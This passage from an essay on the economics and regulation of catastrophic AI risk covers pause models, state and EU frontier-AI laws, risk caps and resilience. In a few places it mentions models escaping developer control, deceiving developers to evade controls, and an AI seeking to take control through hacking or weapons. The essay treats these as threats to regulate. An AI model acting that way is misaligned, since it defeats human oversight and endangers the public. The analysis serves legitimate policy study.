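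Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling just from being in use, so the hazard would have to be halved 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. On Gan's main assumptions, a lab that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months. But if safety research were only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take all 30 months and leave no time to build the stronger models. If it were any less productive, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

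Gan then looks for a policy that does keep them. Under this policy, the lab stops improving its models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety. Its computing power quadruples during that year. It can then repeat its original development path, with every advance exactly a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half and putting the rest into safety.

This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if development goes ahead at full speed in the main scenario. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. They would notice the loss far more than that figure suggests, because they would get nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator can be sure that safety research works as well as Gan assumes,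 7.5 months of initial safety work also leaves a risk of 8%, and customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

Giving up 13% of some services to cut the risk from 75% to 8% looks very favourable partly because the assumed starting risk is so high. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that others give much lower figures, such as 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety and 5% to 10% from the AI researchers. If the risk at full speed were 10%, and the ceiling were lowered to match, the same policy would cut it to about 0.6%, and customers would give up just as much. That would still remove nearly all of the risk, but the reduction would be about 9 percentage points instead of 67.

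The same is true of a milder policy in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The policy moves computing power from customers to safety research without changing the development timetable. It lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%.

The productivity of safety research is even less certain. As in Jones's model of safety spending, nobody has measured it. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates from these figures that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk. The estimates of the risk and of how much research reduces it therefore both rest on the same group's judgment.

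If safety research works less well than assumed, the regulator cannot keep both its promised limit on risk and its promised limit on delay. In Gan's simulations, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the risk ceiling falls 25 months behind if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. The safety standard would then become a moratorium of several years. If the regulator fixed the delay instead, it would have to accept more risk.

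The ceiling also offers less protection than it appears to. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policy's total risk is much lower than that only because its monthly risk is far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk would be more direct, though it would require the same guesses.

Gan's scenario also bears on Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause near the end. In the main version, a year-long pause works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Making safety research three times as productive by the end doesn't change this. The best starting date moves to about the ninth month only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes useless as models improve. Even then, the later pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. Safety researchers therefore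 need to know whether what they learn from today's models will still apply to much stronger ones.

### How delay can add danger

Slowing down without learning anything can increase the risk, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. One proposal in Gan's comparison reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, which slows development by a year. If the safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another proposal, which requires the lab to use an older model for its research, raises the chance by 16.8 points under the same assumption, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

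A pause can also make later progress more abrupt, because computing power keeps growing while the lab waits. This problem is often called a compute overhang. In Gan's scenario, a year's growth doubles the speed of research. A lab that pauses for a year at the start and then returns to full effort does in 11 months what would have taken 18 without the pause, so it finishes only about five months late.

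This pause lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns from it, because the lab spends less time with the dangerous later models. But Gan assumes that the risk from each step doesn't depend on how quickly the lab takes it. If hurried steps are more dangerous, because researchers have less time to test each model before building the next, the overhang could make the pause harmful. A regulator could avoid this problem by also limiting the lab's speed after the pause. In Gan's preferred policy, the lab never develops faster than it would have without the pause. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, since safety research and capability research can look much the same from outside.

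The other danger is that a less careful rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan's model represents this rival only as a 12-month deadline and leaves out its behaviour. A real rival might slow down too, copy the leader's safety research, or, as in the race models, speed up when it sees a chance to win.

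Suppose a country could finish now with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or pause and finish later with a 10% risk. If it pauses, there is a chance q that a rival finishes first with a 40% risk. The pause makes a catastrophe less likely if

0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q < 0.2

which is true when q is below one in three. A short pause by a country with a long lead would probably pass this test, while a long pause by a country with a short lead might not. But the threshold depends on how reckless the rival is. If the rival's risk were 20%, the same as the leader's today, the pause would lower the risk unless the rival was certain to win.

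## How far do laws and proposals follow this reasoning?

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the numbers that these models require. Rules in California, New York and the European Union require AI companies to examine certain dangers but largely let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Some proposals from 2026 go further and would have a government limit the risk.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

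California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

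The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of such companies at about five to eight. Each must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also tell the state about dangers from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Developers may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

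New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment replaced this with California's definition. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate also requires large developers to register with a new state office and pay its running costs.

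The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most advanced models, but sets no threshold in deaths or euros. A risk qualifies if a model could seriously affect areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and if those effects could spread widely. *Article 55* requires developers of such models to test them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

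| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California | No number |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

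The EU has been able to impose its fines only since August 2, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw a model. The office prefers to begin with informal talks. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

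A computing threshold is easy to check before any harm occurs, but it can go out of date quickly. The EU's figure dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The Commission is reviewing the threshold. California's legislators worried about the opposite problem, conceding in their findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk that the law doesn't cover.

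### Did anyone calculate an expected loss?

The findings at the start of SB 53 contain no probability of catastrophe or estimate of the loss. New York's definition has no probability either, and the American thresholds are set only in numbers of people and dollars. A European regulator can classify a model as a systemic risk without calculating a probability.

The two halves of the American threshold, 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, don't match. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths are worth $500 million. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier version of SB 53 set the number at 100 people, as New York's original law did. A hundred deaths are worth exactly $1 billion, so lawmakers in both states started with a figure that fitted ordinary cost-benefit analysis and then moved away from it. The original match may have been a coincidence.

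The larger difference from an expected-loss rule is that the threshold sets only a minimum size of harm. An accident that killed everyone would cause 160 million times as many deaths as one that killed 50 people, but both belong in the same legal category. The words "foreseeable and material" would presumably exclude Pascal's mugger, but they leave unclear whether a company can ignore a chance of one in 10,000. California's legislators came closest to expected-loss reasoning when they said developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but they did not require anyone to measure that proportion.

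A low threshold still makes sense for a law whose main purpose is to gather information. Accidents that kill 50 people are likely to be much more common than accidents that kill millions, so companies and regulators have more chances to learn from them. Both states also require a report, even if nobody was hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. Such reports could provide some of the evidence about near misses that Weil's punitive damages and Gans's learning by use depend on.

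Disclosure rules can also pass a cost-benefit test that ignores extinction. Suppose eight companies each spend $10 million a year complying with SB 53, for a total of $80 million. The law would justify that cost if it prevented one accident with 50 deaths about every six years. If it prevented no such accidents, it would have to lower the yearly chance of an accident that killed every American by about one in 40 million to justify its cost.

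The fines, however, are far too small to make a company bear the harm it might cause. In California, a company that saved $10 million by skipping an evaluation it had promised would risk a fine of at most $1 million for skipping it. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be €1.5 billion. A fine that large could change a decision about a single test, but it is still a tiny fraction of the loss from a global catastrophe. The American laws also depend heavily on what each company promises, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own plan but has much less power over one that wrote a weak plan.

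### Circular A-4

American federal agencies have instructions for calculating the expected costs and benefits of a rule, in the White House budget office's Circular A-4. In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed that the circular explicitly discuss catastrophic and existential risks, and wrote that no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation had yet tried to put a value on controlling misaligned AI. The proposal defined catastrophic risk much more narrowly than the state laws do, covering only threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people.

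Under a companion proposal, each relevant agency would have sent the White House a yearly plan with experts' estimates of how likely such threats were and how much harm they would do. Phillips-Robins also wanted agencies to stop ignoring a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

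The Biden administration revised the Circular in 2023 and lowered its standard discount rate to 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw that revision and restore the 2003 version, which Phillips-Robins had wanted to amend. The 2003 version recommends rates of 3% and 7%. A benefit of $1 billion in ten years is worth about $820 million today at 2%, but only about $510 million at 7%. The choice of rate matters less for AI than for climate change, because many of the people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within a decade or two.

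Neither state needed to follow the Circular, which covers only rules that federal agencies write. But if Congress passed a law on frontier AI and left an agency to fill in the details, the agency would probably have to estimate the costs and benefits of its rules. Guidance on catastrophic risk would then be much more useful than it has been.

### A monthly limit on existential risk

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have suggested, as an example, capping existential risk at 1% per company per month. This cap is much closer to the models than any existing law is, and it resembles the ceiling in Gan's model. Like Bengio's 1%, however, it ignores the cost of lowering the risk.

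As a maximum, 1% a month is extremely high. If three companies stayed exactly at the limit for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30%

In Jones's 2024 model with a γ of 2, AI that brings 10% growth justifies a total risk of up to 4.9%. The three companies would exceed that in less than two months. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29%, which they would exceed in just under a year. Supporters can reply that companies would usually stay well below the cap, as the lab does under Gan's preferred policy.

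Deciding each month whether a company's risk was above or below 1% would be the harder problem. Forecasters disagree so widely that the result would depend largely on who had the burden of proof. Many companies would be unable to show that their risk was below 1%, so requiring them to do so could turn the cap into a ban. If the government instead had to show that a company's risk was above 1%, it would probably fail too, and the cap might never stop anyone. A regulator could replace the probability with something observable, such as whether a model can escape its controls in a test, but choosing a test result that corresponds to 1% would require the same missing theory of how a catastrophe happens.

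### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require leading AI companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

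An opinion writer in The National connects Amodei's first essay on the subject, from September, with the economist Arthur Pigou's early study of externalities, which dealt with factory smoke. The writer adds that smoke was visible and came from a known factory, whereas even an AI system's developers can't predict everything it might do.

Anthropic's experience suggests that one company's restraint may achieve little. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A rule that applied to every leading company could have a larger effect, although it would not bind companies abroad.

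Delaying AI's benefits by 90 days would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points, on the same assumptions that gave a break-even figure of 0.4 points for a one-year delay. The 90-day figure rises to about 0.2 points if AI would also have halved the death rate. Both figures may be too high, because the wait would restrict the use of a model for building its successor, and customers might still get the model on time. But a company would have to wait again after every large advance, and four 90-day waits add up to almost a year.

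As with other delays, the value of each wait depends on what people learn from it, in this case what evaluators can find in two or three months that the company would have missed.

President Trump has preferred a voluntary approach. In September 2026 he announced that leading technology executives had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such a promise does little to slow a race unless outsiders can check that companies keep it.

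### Asking a court to stop development

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofit Public Citizen and other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

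Using the leaders' warnings is a clever response to the lack of reliable probabilities, because a company can hardly call a danger absurd when its own chief executive describes it in public. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has put the risk at around 20%. But by Jones's limits, even a 20% risk could be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate, so a court following this reasoning would need evidence of AI's medical benefits as well as its dangers.

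A California court also can't stop a laboratory in another country, so a halt could let a less careful rival catch up. Executives could also learn to keep quiet about risks. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require chief executives to discuss extinction risk in interviews.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor object to coercion based on probabilities that nobody can justify to a sceptic. Their objection is much stronger against blocking a training run than against requiring disclosure. A company that has to publish a safety plan loses little freedom, and citizens get some of the evidence they would need to judge a stricter rule.

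The existing laws give the public only part of that evidence. Californians can read the plans and summaries that companies publish, but companies may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. Incident reports and assessments of models in internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped somebody make a weapon could help the next person do it. But it also prevents voters from checking the evidence on what may be the most dangerous systems.

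Independent auditors could partly solve the problem by examining evidence that the public can't see. An Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 requires audits of large developers' compliance with safety rules, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The experts whom Romanosky and colleagues questioned in early 2025 had put mandatory audits among the least promising measures, so they were too pessimistic about at least the politics. California passed laws in September 2026 to register auditors and set standards for them, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that these laws don't require AI companies to be audited.

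If a government gained the power to block training, it could publish in advance the kinds of test results that would lead it to act, and give written reasons each time it did. A company could then challenge a decision without having to prove that the chance of extinction was 0.4% rather than 3%. Citizens would also know what the standard was, though they might still disagree with it.

### Who gains from the rules?

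Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that large companies want expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. This is plausible, since OpenAI could easily afford a staff of lawyers and evaluators whose cost could ruin a startup.

The state laws offer some evidence for the charge. California's legislators noted that the major developers had already created safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly requires these companies to do what they were already doing. But the main duties don't apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which makes the laws a poor way to keep startups out. The laws also prevent a large company from quietly dropping its plan when a competitor catches up.

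The design of the stricter rules Amodei supports is better evidence of his motives than the fact that he supports them, because he would do so whether he wanted to protect the public or Anthropic. A wait that applied only to the strongest models would hold back the leading companies and give smaller ones time to catch up. Requiring every developer to have government-approved evaluators in its offices would favor the leaders. Exempting small companies reduces the danger of regulatory capture but leaves any dangerous model they build outside the rules, and lawmakers can't solve both problems with a single revenue threshold.

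### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some people worry that officials will spend their limited time on extinction risk while AI is already being used for fraud, deepfakes and unfair decisions about workers. Recent European policy seems at first to support this worry. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk uses of AI, including hiring and credit decisions, until December 2027. National Law Review notes that the systemic-risk rules stayed on schedule.

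Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), however, gives a more ordinary reason for the EU's decision: the technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. EU rules requiring that users be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake took effect in August. California and New York have passed laws on present harms alongside their catastrophe laws. In September California banned employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone, and in October New York restricted manipulative chatbots for minors.

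Legislators can evidently deal with both catastrophic and everyday harms from AI. Regulators may find it harder, because an official who spends a month examining one frontier model can't spend that month investigating discrimination in hiring. The conflict is smaller for measures that help with both, such as incident reports, outside testing and better computer security.

### Resilience as an alternative

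In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for institutional reform and for making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the systems are. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence.

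Much of the case for resilience holds even if the chance of extinction is zero. Suppose a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage happens every five years on average. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, so a programme that costs $1 billion a year would cover its cost by halving the damage. The programme might fund backup systems in hospitals or quicker repairs to widely used software.

People who fear extinction should also want some of these measures. An AI system that tried to take control would presumably have to break into computers or get hold of a weapon, and good security would make both harder. But no one knows how well ordinary defences would work against a system much more capable than the people using them, so someone who puts the risk at 20% will probably want limits on development as well.

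The argument for resilience also depends on the speed of change. If organisations really do set the pace, they will have years to adapt to each new danger, but if AI improves itself abruptly, a reform that takes five years could arrive too late. In that case, Amodei's short waits could give hospitals and software companies more time, so resilience is compatible with some limits on speed.

The table shows the share of the risk that each measure would have to remove if its only benefit were preventing a global catastrophe. The low risk estimate is the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the high one is the researchers' lower median of 5%. The first two rows use Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions. The other two use Jones's, and the higher figure in each range assumes a halved death rate.

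| Measure | Needed cut in risk (percentage points) | Share of a 0.38% risk | Share of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules that cost $1 billion | 0.00015 | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| Safety research that costs $10 billion | 0.0015 | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| A 90-day delay to AI's benefits | 0.1–0.2 | 26–58% | 2–4% |
| A one-year delay to AI's benefits | 0.4–0.9 | More than all of it | 8–18% |

Reporting rules and research look worthwhile under both estimates, as long as they do some good. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A resilience programme can pass the test on its ordinary benefits alone, so the table can omit it.

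The one-year delay can be justified only on the high estimate. The 90-day delay is the most contested case. If the superforecasters are right, it is justified only if three months of testing would eliminate at least 25% of all the danger from AI, which seems very unlikely. If the researchers are right, testing would need to eliminate only 2%, or 4% if AI would also have extended lives.
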